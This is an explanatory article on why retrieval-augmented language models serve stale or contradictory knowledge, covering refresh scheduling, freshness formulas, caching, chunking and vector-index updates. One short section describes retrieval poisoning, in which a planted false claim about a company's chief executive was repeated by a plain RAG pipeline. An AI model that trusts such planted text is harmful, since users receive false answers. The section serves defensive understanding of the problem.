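# Stale and Inconsistent Knowledge Bases in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

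## What does it mean for a retrieval-augmented model's knowledge to be stale or inconsistent?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching passages from a stored collection of text and giving them to a language model along with the question, so the model does not have to rely only on what it learned in training. The knowledge base consists of this collection and everything the system computes from it. An answer drawn from the retrieved passages can only be as current as those passages.

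A knowledge base is stale when it holds something that was once correct but no longer matches its source or the world. It is inconsistent when it holds two statements, or two derived records, that cannot both be true at the same time. The two faults often occur together, because an unfinished update leaves old and new versions side by side, but either can occur alone. For example, a knowledge base that nobody has updated for two years may be consistent but wrong about every fact that has changed since.

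### From document to answer

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, divide the work of a RAG system into an offline phase and an online phase. Offline, the system splits each document into short pieces called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The system stores these vectors in a vector index, a data structure for finding near neighbours quickly. Online, the system embeds each incoming question with the same model, and the retriever picks the handful of chunks whose vectors lie closest to the question's vector. A language model called the reader then writes the answer from those chunks. Many systems add a step between the retriever and the reader, which Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation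 (RAG) Systems*, describe as re-ranking. In this step, a slower model scores each retrieved chunk against the question and reorders the list.

The name and the basic design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained a system that fetched five or ten of them per question. In their model the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over the fetched chunks z:

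P(y | x) = Σ P_ret(z | x) · P_gen(y | x, z)

The first factor measures how well a chunk matches the question, and it grows with the dot product of their vectors. The second is the probability that the reader gives that answer after reading that chunk. Neither factor has a term for time. If two chunks differ only in the name of an office-holder, they match a question about the office roughly equally well, even if one is out of date.

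In 2020, researchers hoped this design would fix outdated model memory. A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, where individual facts are hard to correct. But people can read and write to a text index, as Lewis and colleagues pointed out, so an operator can change the system's answers by editing a document.

They tested the idea by swapping an index built from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia with one built from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between those dates, then asked the same trained model a template question about each post ("Who is the President of Peru?") with each index.

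| | Correct on 2016 leaders | Correct on 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The swap worked without any retraining. The same table also provides an early measurement of staleness. On facts that had changed, the system was right 4% of the time with an index two years out of date. Accuracy was 12% when the 2018 index was used for questions about 2016 leaders, probably because a 2018 article can still mention the previous holder of an office, while a 2016 article cannot mention the next one. Even with the matching index, the system failed on about three leaders in ten, so a current index does not guarantee a correct answer.

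*Atlas* (2022) describes a later, larger retrieval-augmented model and reports a similar test on 806 questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. After training on 2017 answers, the model gave the correct 2017 answer to 57.7% of the questions with a 2017 index. With a 2020 index, it gave the correct 2020 answer to 53.1%, compared with 1.5% when it still had the 2017 index.

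Both experiments replaced the whole store with a snapshot from a single date. Some working systems still do this. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support tool in which each refresh points retrieval at the newest snapshot and leaves earlier content in storage, where it can't be retrieved. Other systems update their stores piece by piece, and a modern knowledge base also holds many things besides documents and their vectors.

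### One change of chief executive

PayPal (2026) announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores would become its chief executive on 1 March. Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that Alex Chriss was stepping down after two and a half years and that Jamie Miller, the chief financial and operating officer, would fill in until Lores arrived. In an imaginary assistant that answers questions about companies, the name "Alex Chriss" appears before the change in at least seven places along the path that supplies its information, and each needs a different event to correct it.

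| Copy | What it holds | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | A web page naming Chriss | Someone edits the page or publishes a new one |
| Crawled copy | The page as last downloaded | The crawler visits again |
| Chunk | A passage cut from the download | The system splits the new text and drops the old passage |
| Embedding | A vector computed from the old passage | The embedding model runs on the new passage |
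| Graph edge | PayPal – chief executive – Alex Chriss | An extraction program reads the new text and retires the old edge |
| Written summary | A company profile composed by a model | A model writes the profile again |
| Cached answer | A reply saved from an earlier question | The entry expires or someone deletes it |

(A graph edge is one link in a knowledge graph, a store of entities joined by relations.)

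The delays range from minutes to weeks. Crawling a changed page can take a few days to a few weeks, according to Google's guidance for website owners. Re-indexing is quick once it starts. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, new embeddings may take a few minutes to appear in searches after a sync. But the customer has to run that sync every time a file is added, changed or removed, so most of the delay is probably the wait for a person or a schedule to start it.

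Structured records can trail much further behind. *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) compared Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, with Wikipedia. For facts needed to answer a random sample of questions to a virtual assistant, Wikidata lagged Wikipedia by 69 days on average.

Caches lag by design because they reuse earlier work. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, keep finished answers, lists of search results and page text in three separate caches. From repeated crawls, they estimate a half-life of 16 days for the pages behind corporate and policy questions. They tolerate a 10% risk of staleness for an answer, 20% for a result list and 35% for page text. Under their simpler, rule-based formula, those settings keep an answer about a company for roughly a day and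 a half, a result list for about four days and page text for about ten.

So on one afternoon in March the assistant could hold a new chunk, an old edge and an older cached reply, and the name it gives the user would depend on which copy it used.

Even the source page can be out of date, because pages that were accurate when published stay online after the facts change. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found the PayPal case in a deployed product. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with live web search, the date 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Chriss was the company's chief executive. The model searched PayPal's own site once, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on that site. Lores had held the job for five months by then. The error was not typical. When the model gave an answer to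 a plain open question about a recently changed fact, it was correct 93.5% of the time.

Valid time is the period in which a fact holds in the world, and recorded time is when the system stored it. The fact that Lores is chief executive has a valid time beginning on 1 March 2026, but an assistant that stored the press release on the day of publication has a recorded time of 3 February. If that assistant had answered from its newest record without checking valid time, it would have named him as chief executive almost four weeks early.

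### Where the contradictions sit

Two stored documents can contradict each other. Kim and colleagues give the everyday example of a store that contains both version 1 and version 2 of a manual. A 2024 article that names Chriss and a March 2026 article that names Lores are each true of their date, so they do not strictly conflict. They come to conflict when the system cuts them into chunks and leaves their dates behind in a page header or metadata field, so that only present-tense sentences with different names remain. Similarity search cannot identify the current sentence because, as *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) observes, the old and new values score almost the same.

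A source can also disagree with a record derived from it. *EA-Graph* (2026), which presents a memory for coding agents, treats a derived fact as stale if its source has changed since extraction. The system stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact span of text behind each fact. When the span no longer matches its hash, the system refuses any query that depends on that fact. This would catch the old PayPal edge if someone had edited the page behind it, but not if the firm had put up a new page and left the old one unchanged.

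A derived record can become wrong even when its source text hasn't changed. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that stores a list of a person's "important contacts", derived from calendar entries by a rule the person chose. If the person changes the rule, the list becomes wrong although the calendar entries stay the same. The system must then detect the change and recompute the list. In one comparison, a memory that never detected such changes served correct values for 7.5% of the affected items. Another detected nearly every change and had its language model recompute the values, but got only 6.7% right. A score based only on final answers would rate the two about equally bad, without showing that the first failed at detection and the second at recomputation. The recomputation step looks fixable, because the main experiments used small models, and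 a Claude model that saw all the relevant records came close to exact recomputation.

The remaining conflict is between retrieved text and what the reader learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of contradictions in language data, identifies new information as a common cause. Either source can be the older one. A reader trained in 2025 has learned the name Chriss, and a retrieved passage naming Lores corrects it, which is what RAG is for. But if a reader trained in the summer of 2026 uses a store last synced that January, retrieval supplies the outdated name.

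Researchers usually sort these conflicts a little differently. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a standard classification with three types of conflict, which occur between the prompt and the model's memory, between retrieved texts, or within the model's memory, where rewording a question changes the answer. This classification covers only the prompt and the model's parameters, so it leaves out conflicts between a source and its outdated summary. This gap matters because if the summary reaches the reader without the source, the prompt contains no inconsistency for the reader to find.

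### Stale answers, misses and inventions

If someone asks the assistant in April 2026 who runs PayPal, "Alex Chriss" is a stale answer because it gives an old value of the right fact. If the retriever instead fetches a passage about who runs HP, the firm that Lores left, that is a miss, because it has found the wrong fact. A name that was never correct and appears in no passage is an invention, or hallucination. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) distinguishes stale results from misses for the top-ranked passage, and the distinction extends naturally to answers. It matters when fixing the system, because deleting superseded text doesn't correct a miss, and a better retriever may fetch the old value as readily as the new one.

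An old index can cause a system to miss information rather than return an outdated version of it. *LENS* (2026) describes a test in which two retrieval systems kept using an index after the document collection had grown. On questions about the added documents, their exact-match scores fell by 28.0 and 28.8 percentage points. The systems failed on these questions because the index lacked the documents, and there was no older answer to return.

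Whether a stale answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *Conflicts in Texts* uses the word for output that departs from real-world facts or from the given input. A stale answer departs from the facts but may follow the input exactly. It will then pass any check that tests only whether the retrieved passages support it, and it can carry a genuine citation. For a user, a stale answer is arguably worse than no answer, and *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on outdated information, scores it that way, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong or misleading answer.

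### Ageing and poisoning

Knowledge can become stale or inconsistent without anyone intending harm, whereas poisoning requires an attacker to write false or malicious text and get it into the store. In an example from *Architecture Matters* (2026), the knowledge base contained a planted claim that Rishad Premji became chief executive of Wipro, an Indian technology firm, in 2016. A plain RAG pipeline repeated the planted name. An agent-based system found that several documents named Abidali Neemuchwala and only one named Premji, and it chose the majority answer, which was correct.

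*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses "poisoning", a term for deliberate attacks, to describe an outdated document turning a model away from a correct answer. The term can mislead, because the paper's evidence comes from authentic, dated official sources that once supported the right answer, and a forgery check would pass all of them. Choosing the answer found in the most documents also fails just after a real change, when most documents still give the old value. On 1 March 2026, the web held two and a half years of pages naming Chriss as PayPal's chief executive and less than a month of pages about Lores, so a majority vote would have given the outdated answer, Chriss.

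## How often must a knowledge base be refreshed to stay current?

A stored copy of a page is out of date from the time the page changes until the system next downloads it. The share of time it spends out of date depends on how often the page changes and how often the system downloads it. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived this relation for web crawlers, the programs that download pages for search engines. Their formulas apply equally well to the copies in a RAG system.

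### Freshness and age

At any moment, a copy has a freshness of 1 if it matches its source and 0 if it doesn't, so its average freshness is the share of time it matches. Its age is zero while it matches, and otherwise the time since the source changed. If every page in two stores is out of date, both stores have a freshness of 0, but one that missed only yesterday's changes has a much lower age than one that missed last year's.

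The model treats changes as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate λ. Suppose the system refreshes its copy every I units of time. The chance that the page is still unchanged a time t after a refresh is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the interval from 0 to I gives

average freshness = (1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

Freshness thus depends only on λI, the expected number of changes between two refreshes. The same method gives the average age:

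average age = I × [1/2 − 1/(λI) + (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)²]

For a page that changes once a week on average, the formulas give these values:

| Refresh | Average freshness | Average age | Chance that five such pages are all current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.63 | 22 hours | 10% |
| Daily | 0.93 | 33 minutes | 70% |
| Hourly | 0.997 | 4 seconds | 99% |

Refreshing as often as the page changes gives a freshness of only 0.63 because the changes fall at random. Some weeks have none and others have several, and a change just after a refresh goes unnoticed for almost a week. The average ages look small because the time when the copy is correct counts as zero. With daily refresh, an outdated copy has been out of date for about eight hours on average.

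The last column matters most for questions that draw on several documents. If an answer needs five pages and each is current 93% of the time, all five are current only about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). This assumes that the pages change independently and that the system refreshes them at unrelated times. Refreshing all five together every night would raise the figure only to about 71%.

When refreshes are frequent, the stale share is close to λI/2, so halving it takes twice as many refreshes. A freshness of 0.8 requires about two refreshes per change, and 0.95 requires about ten. Spacing refreshes evenly also helps. If they happen at random times, average freshness falls to 1/(1 + λI), which is 0.50 instead of 0.63 for the weekly case.

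All of these figures compare a copy with its source, so the outdated article on PayPal's site would have a perfect freshness of 1 in any store that had downloaded its latest version.

### Sharing out a limited number of refreshes

Few operators can refresh everything as often as they would like, and it seems natural to visit each page in proportion to how often it changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that this is a mistake. They took two pages, one changing nine times a day and the other once a day. With a single refresh a day to share between them, the formula gives:

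| Sharing rule | Freshness of fast page | Freshness of slow page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to change rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| All to the slow page | 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

On average, a refreshed copy of the fast page stays correct for 2 hours 40 minutes, and a refreshed copy of the slow page stays correct for a day. Proportional sharing gives nine tenths of the refreshes to the fast page, where each refresh helps least.

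A larger budget weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. With ten refreshes a day, proportional sharing gives an average of 0.63 and equal sharing gives 0.69. The best split gives 0.71, with about seven refreshes for the fast page and three for the slow one. In another example from the same paper, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day and share five daily refreshes. The best allocation is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 refreshes a day, respectively, so the page that changes most often gets none.

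Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. About 23% of the pages changed more than once a day. From the measured change rates, they predicted the freshness of a store that averages one refresh per page per month. It was 0.12 when refreshes were shared in proportion to change rate, 0.57 when they were shared equally, and 0.62 with the best allocation. Equal sharing is nearly as good as the best allocation and doesn't require estimating any page's change rate, so it is a sensible default for a small team.

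Ceasing to refresh a page makes sense only if freshness is the right goal, because the copy stays stale and its age grows without limit. When Cho and Garcia-Molina minimised average age instead, the five pages each got between 0.84 and 1.09 refreshes a day, with slightly more for those that changed faster. Age is often the better measure for a RAG system, since a week-old staff list is usually more useful than a three-year-old one even if both contain an error.

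### Where the model stops applying

The two-page result assumes that every page matters equally, but users usually ask about some pages constantly and others never. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) reports that researchers added importance weights to the definition of freshness in 2003, which substantially changed the best schedule.

A later treatment from Google, by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, maximises the share of requests that meet a current copy. At each step the crawler refreshes the page with the highest value of

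(share of requests / λ) × [1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt)]

where t is the time since its last refresh. The bracket climbs from 0 towards 1 as the copy gets older, so a page's value can never exceed its share of requests divided by its change rate. If that ceiling is too low, the page never reaches the front of the queue. Applied to the two pages above, with one refresh a day, the rule ignores the fast page until it attracts about 70% of the requests.

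*Scholarly Context Not Found*, a study of dead and altered links in research articles, cites earlier work in which more popular pages changed faster. Allocating refreshes in proportion to change rate may therefore do less harm in practice than in an example where every page gets equal traffic, because the pages refreshed most would also tend to be the ones people ask about.

The harm from outdated text also varies, from a drug dose that can injure someone to a banner that affects no answer. An operator can allow for this by multiplying each page's share of requests by the harm a wrong answer could do. Many detected changes are harmless. Mansoor and colleagues, whose caching system is described above, had a language model judge 396 cases in which a page had changed within a day, and only 34.3% of the changes would have made a stored answer wrong. The share was 67% for questions about things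 like traffic and weather, but one case in 22 for settled facts. A change rate measured from page text therefore overstates how fast the facts on the page change, sometimes greatly.

A constant random rate of change is also only an approximation. In the 1999 data, it fitted pages that changed every ten days on average well, but daily visits could not show how changes clustered within a day. *Timely crawling of high-quality ephemeral new content* (2013) notes that change rates follow daily and weekly patterns. A report on a breaking story may change twenty times in an afternoon and never again, so a monthly average describes neither period. Regular changes are easier to handle. If a supplier posts new prices every Monday at 9:00 and the system downloads them at 9:05, one visit a week gives a freshness of 0.9995, compared with 0.63 for random changes.

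Some sources announce their changes, and if these announcements were perfectly reliable, crawlers would not need to guess when a page had changed. On the open web, they are unreliable. Busa-Fekete and colleagues examined sitemaps, which are lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers, for a set of pages where another team had treated them as perfect. Fewer than one in five announcements corresponded to a real change, and fewer than half of the real changes were announced. This is partly because publishers and crawlers disagree about what counts as a change, for instance whether a corrected typo does.

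Such signals still help if the system weighs them properly. In the Google model, the chance that a copy is current equals e^(−αt) × qⁿ, where t is the time since the last refresh, α is the rate of unannounced changes, n is the number of announcements in that time, and q is the share of announcements that are false. Suppose a page changes weekly, announces half its changes and sends four false announcements for every true one. A day after a refresh, its copy has a 93% chance of being current if no announcement has arrived, 74% after one and 60% after two. An announcement is therefore a reason to refresh this page sooner, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the page hasn't changed.

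### Reusing a stored answer

A cached answer is also a copy, and it goes stale when any page it was based on changes. Caching is useful because people repeat their requests. Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolCaching* that over 40% of the calls a language model made to outside tools in a film-recommendation dataset were repeats. A semantic cache also reuses an answer when the embedding of a new question is similar to that of an old one.

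The usual protection against staleness is an expiry time, after which the system discards the entry. Zhai and colleagues have a language model classify each request and suggest default lifetimes of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. *Cortex* (2025) uses a judge model to score how lasting each result is from 1 to 10, which influences the expiry time. Both methods depend on a model's prediction of how quickly a kind of fact changes.

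Mansoor and colleagues estimate the rate from observed changes instead. Their system reuses an entry only if the new question is similar enough and the estimated chance of staleness is below a budget. In the rule-based version, that chance for an entry of age t is

P(stale) = 1 − 2^(−mt/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time in which half of the pages behind that class of question change, and m is 1.5 for answers, 1.2 for lists of search results and 1.0 for page text. The half-life is 3 hours for questions about scores and prices, 15 hours for financial and other news, and 22 days for settled facts. The formula uses this data and a risk budget, the stated tolerance for error, to set an expiry time for each class. With a 10% budget, answers in those classes expire after 18 minutes, 91 minutes and a little over two days. Two days is needlessly short for a historical fact, since nearly all the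 changes behind that half-life were cosmetic.

The experiment used 8,072 questions, expanded to 31,201 with paraphrases. The researchers downloaded the pages behind each question, repeated the downloads after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days, and then simulated how different caches would have behaved. They counted a reused result as stale if the text of an underlying page had changed at all. After 24 hours the results were:

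| Cache | Stale among reused results | Searches saved |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity plus a fixed expiry time | 14.9% | 72% |
| vCache, which learns similarity thresholds | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM, which groups similar questions | 5.2% | 96% |
| Three caches, each entry expiring at its half-life | 23.1% | 99% |
| Three caches with the rule-based risk budget | 3.3% | 98% |
| Three caches with a learned risk model | 0.1% | 97% |

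A cache that uses the half-life as its expiry time keeps entries until there is a 50% chance that their pages have changed, so the 23.1% is unsurprising. Much of the rule-based system's advantage over that version comes from its stricter limits. But the team also tested the simpler caches with expiry times from 0.01 to 1.5 times their defaults, and no setting beat the rule-based system on both measures.

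The learned model is a small neural network that uses features such as a website's past volatility and the type of answer. Its 0.1% stale rate did not carry over to other data. On EvolvingQA, a set of questions whose answers have recorded changes, it reused stored answers for 15.6% of the questions, and 29.2% of those answers were stale. On DailyQA, which covers sport, finance and current events, it reused almost nothing. The rule-based version reused answers for 25.1% of the DailyQA questions, and 16.3% of those answers were stale, exceeding its 10% limit. Keeping within a staleness budget depends on accurate change rates, which an operator would have to measure on their own sources.

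Reusing a stored answer for a similar question can be wrong even when the answer is fresh. For example, questions about the price of an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 16 Pro have nearly identical embeddings but need different answers. The system of Mansoor and colleagues therefore also compares the names in the two questions. This check blocked 15 of 20 deliberately confusing pairs, all of which would have passed on similarity alone.

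An operator who controls the documents does not need to estimate how often to refresh. *FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) stores each answer with the versions of the company filings it came from, and indexes the answers that depend on each filing. When a filing changes, the system deletes those answers. In a test of 208 requests mixed with updates, this cache avoided 52.88% of the calls to the language model and produced no stale outputs. The same cache without the deletions avoided just as many calls and produced 46 stale outputs, as did a cache with a fixed expiry time. The guarantee against stale outputs covers only the recorded versions, so it fails if a filing changes and nobody records the new version.

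Another approach is to retrieve again for every question and check whether the stored answer still fits the new passages. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by changing the numbers in source documents after the system had cached its answers. A cache based on similarity alone then gave wrong stored answers to 35% of the questions from one dataset and 51.5% from another, compared with 0% and 1.5% for a cache with the checks. But averaged over all test conditions, the checked cache ran only 1.04 to 1.07 times as fast as a system with no answer cache, while the unchecked cache ran 1.73 to 1.95 times as fast.

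The 51.5% also overstates the damage from staleness. On that dataset, 88% of reused answers disagreed with the reference even when the question was an exact repeat and no document had changed, compared with 91% after the alterations. Most of those answers were probably wrong when the cache stored them. On the other dataset, the share rose from 37% to 56%, which is better evidence of harm from outdated answers.

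### Schedules, notifications and fetching on demand

A system can detect that a page has changed by checking it on a schedule, receiving a notification, or fetching it when someone asks a question.

| Method | Time until the system sees a change | What the operator pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | Half the interval on average, so 12 hours if daily | Every visit, including visits to unchanged pages |
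| Notification | Little more than the delivery time, if the notice arrives | Roughly one download per notice, including false ones |
| Fetching at question time | None for the pages fetched | At least one request per question, and the user's wait |

Much scheduled refreshing is wasted on pages that have not changed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53% of search engines' crawling finds an unchanged page. A system can instead send a conditional request, which asks the server to return the page only if it has changed. In a test by Mansoor and colleagues, 6 of 53 servers (11.3%) confirmed that a page was unchanged, and nearly all the others sent the whole page again. The requests averaged 565 milliseconds, so they saved little time.

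Fetching pages at question time adds a delay, and sometimes a fee, to each question. According to Zhai and colleagues, a web search typically takes 0.7 to 2 seconds and costs about $5 per thousand calls, while fetching a Wikipedia page takes 0.2 to 1 second and is free. In the test by Mansoor's team, the median page took 0.9 seconds to arrive, but one in ten took more than 2.2 seconds. If a question needs five pages fetched in parallel, the system has to wait for the slowest, and the wait would exceed 2.2 seconds for about 41% of such questions.

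Fetching pages on demand can still take fewer downloads than refreshing the whole store. A daily refresh of a 100,000-page store takes 100,000 downloads. If users ask 5,000 questions a day and each draws on five pages, fetching on demand takes only 25,000. In *Towards Optimal Tradeoff Between Data Freshness and Update Cost in Information-update Systems*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that if fetching takes negligible time, postponing each update until a request arrives never raises the total cost of updates and staleness. They also showed that the system should update whenever serving the old copy would cost at least as much as fetching a new one. For example, if a search costs half a cent and each day of age costs the operator a tenth of a cent per answer, the system should never serve a result that is five or more days old. Refreshing earlier may cost less overall,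 because the new copy also serves later requests.

It is reasonable to assume that fetching takes negligible time when an app receives petrol prices, but not when a chat assistant has to download and read five web pages. Fetching on demand also requires the system to know which pages to fetch, and an old index can miss some of them. Using a live search engine avoids the operator's old index but depends on how often the search company refreshes its own.

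Working systems combine the methods. *OpenTableRAG* (2026), which answers questions from a company's financial tables, updates its indexes of table and column descriptions whenever those descriptions change, which rarely happens. About half the tables get new data every day, so it rebuilds its index of cell values each midnight, when traffic is low. A value added to a table at 9 a.m. is therefore missing from that index for at least 15 hours.

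## Why does an index lag behind its documents even when it is updated?

For answers to reflect a new version of a document, the system must do more than download it. It must detect the change, delete the old chunks, split the new text, embed the new chunks, insert their vectors into the index and make them visible to searches. Each step can fail or finish late, so an index can lag behind documents the system already has.

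### One update, step by step

Suppose a shop rewrites its refund policy, shortening it from twelve chunks to nine and cutting the refund period from 30 days to 14.

The system usually detects a changed document by comparing a hash of the new text with the stored hash. If the hash covers the whole web page, a new advert triggers a pointless update. If it covers only the extracted text, the system misses a price that changes inside an image. Withdrawn documents are the easiest to overlook, because there is no new text to compare. If a shop takes down a policy, the policy's chunks stay searchable until the system checks its list of stored documents against the source's list.

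To delete the old chunks, the system must know which ones came from the policy. Some systems number chunks by position and let new ones overwrite old ones. Here the new chunks would replace numbers 1 to 9 and leave 10 to 12 in place. These leftovers, called orphaned chunks, belong to no current document, but searches still find them. If chunk 11 mentions the 30-day period, the assistant can keep quoting that period and citing a policy that no longer includes it. To prevent this, the system can store a document identifier and version number with each chunk, then delete every chunk from an earlier version.

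Splitting and embedding can stop halfway, for example when an embedding service times out after the sixth of nine chunks. The last three chunks are then missing from the index. If the system has already saved the document's new hash, its next check will find no difference and skip the document, so the chunks can stay missing until the next edit. Saving the hash only after the final step avoids this.

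The order of deletion and insertion determines what users see during an update. If deletion comes first, the retriever finds nothing for a question about refunds until the new chunks are inserted. If insertion comes first, it may return "14 days" and "30 days" together. Each of these periods is short, but with 10,000 updates a day that take 20 seconds each, an average of 2.3 documents are mid-update at any moment. A safer method is to write the new chunks under a new version number, hide them until all nine are ready, and then switch the document to that version in one operation. LinkedIn's support tool does much the same with whole snapshots. A version check also stops a slow, older job from overwriting the work of a newer one.

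Even a finished insertion may not be searchable at once, because some systems collect new entries and add them to the index in batches.

### How an edit moves chunk boundaries

Changing one sentence can force a system to re-embed text that has not changed. Suppose the system splits a 3,000-token article into ten chunks of up to 304 tokens (words or parts of words). Adding five tokens to the first chunk pushes its last five into the second, which pushes five into the third, and so on to the end. All ten chunks now differ from the old ones, so none of the stored vectors can be reused. Adding five tokens to the last chunk changes only that chunk. Even a small insertion at a random point therefore changes about half the chunks on average.

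Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, measured how much text had to be re-embedded across 120 pairs of consecutive Wikipedia revisions, 62 in Chinese and 58 in English. They reused a vector only if its chunk was byte-for-byte identical in both versions. In one English article, editors had changed about 0.13% of the text, but 49% had to be re-embedded with fixed-size chunking and 8% with paragraph-based chunking.

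Paragraph-based chunking packs whole paragraphs together up to a limit, here 400 tokens, so the boundaries usually return to their old places soon after an edit. Content-defined chunking, which comes from file synchronisation, computes a fingerprint from the words themselves and cuts where the fingerprint meets a fixed condition. The same passage therefore tends to produce the same cuts wherever it moves in the document. The averages cover the 116 articles that all three methods could process:

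| | Fixed-size | Paragraph-based | Content-defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-embedded, English | 57% | 38% | 43% |
| Re-embedded, Chinese | 68% | 56% | 54% |
| Re-embedded, small English edits (up to 5%) | 46% | 25% | 27% |
| Re-embedded, small Chinese edits (up to 5%) | 62% | 45% | 36% |
| Evidence found, English | 96.7% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Evidence found, Chinese | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The last two rows show the share of questions for which the retrieved chunks, up to 2,048 tokens in total, contained enough evidence for an answer. The differences are too small to rank the methods, so paragraph-based chunking saved a good deal of work with little or no visible loss in retrieval quality.

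Two further tests support the explanation that shifting chunk boundaries cause the extra re-embedding. When the researchers inserted 1% of new text at the start of an article, fixed-size chunking re-embedded everything, but when they inserted it at the end, fixed-size chunking re-embedded only about 12%. The other two methods re-embedded less than 30% wherever the text was inserted. In a smaller sample, about half of the text that fixed-size chunking re-embedded was in chunks whose full wording already appeared in the old version.

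The choice between paragraph-based and content-defined chunking is less clear. Raising the paragraph-based limit from 400 to 448 tokens increased its English share from 38% to 46%, because paragraph regrouping spreads further when chunks are larger. Content-defined chunking failed on four Chinese articles because the software relied on spaces to find word boundaries. Fixed-size chunking with overlapping text, a common variant, saved almost no re-embedding, had 10–26% more text to embed, and found 3 to 4 points less evidence in English.

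A system gets these savings only if it compares a document's new chunks with the old ones before embedding them. If it deletes the document and processes it afresh, it has to embed every chunk again at each update.

### Which changes need a new embedding?

If the index stores each function of a program as one unit, edits do not move the boundaries between units, and the system can check whether a changed function needs a new vector. In *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CIPBench, a benchmark of 8,936 real updates to 2,366 functions in ten open-source projects, with search queries taken from the projects' issue reports. For each function, they measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the vectors of its first and last versions. They then checked whether replacing the old vector changed which correct functions appeared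 in any query's top ten results.

Changes to a function's signature (its parameters and types) generally moved its vector most. In the Go project cobra, the median movement for these changes was 85 times that for comments, formatting and similar edits. But a large movement matters only if searches tend to find the function. Among functions whose vectors moved more than their project's median and that already appeared in the results of at least three queries, replacing the vector changed the results for 23% to 56% of the functions, depending on the project. Among functions whose vectors moved less than the median and that appeared in no results, replacing the vector changed nothing in six of the seven projects that had such functions.

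Small movements can also lower recall, the share of correct functions that the search finds. In flask, a Python web framework, recall fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when two functions moved by only 0.02 and 0.05. In another flask case, four moderate edits together caused a query to lose its only correct result, so a rule that judges each edit separately can miss gradual drift.

CIPBench then tests which functions to re-embed first when there is time for only some of them. The table gives the share of queries that lost at least 0.1 of their recall, compared with re-embedding everything:

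| Which functions go first | 30% re-embedded | 50% re-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Most recently changed | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Most often in search results | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Most substantive changes in the past | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Largest actual vector movement | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The last row is for comparison; no real system could use it, since measuring the movement requires the new embeddings. Of the usable signals, a count of past substantive changes did best, and recency did slightly worse than random choice. Combining the count with three other signals did not improve the result.

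Skipping functions whose current text matches the indexed text is always safe. It avoided 49% of the embeddings in aiohttp, where developers had often changed type annotations and later restored them, but less than 3% in six of the ten projects. Skipping edits that touched only comments was unsafe because comments contain ordinary words that queries can match. It missed 2 of the 19 functions in flask whose changes affected retrieval, and 2 of 8 in click.

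Re-embedding 2,366 functions would probably take a modern GPU only seconds, so this kind of selection matters mainly for much larger collections. It also saves only the embedding step. The system must still replace the stored text of any function it skips, or the reader will receive the old version.

### Stored vectors that no search can find

Comparing a query with every stored vector is slow, so most large systems use an approximate index. A widely used type is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at an entry point, moves to a linked vector closer to the query, and repeats this until no linked vector is closer. Sparse upper layers let the search cross the collection in a few steps before it reaches the bottom layer, which holds every vector. The search examines only a small fraction of the vectors, but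 it can find a vector only if another one links to it.

Xiao, Zhan and colleagues showed in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) how updates break these links. HNSW marks a deleted point but leaves it in the graph until a new vector takes its place. The index then picks new links for the old point's neighbours. Each neighbour can keep only a limited number of links, so it may drop an existing one. If that was the only link to another point, searches can no longer reach that point unless it is the entry point.

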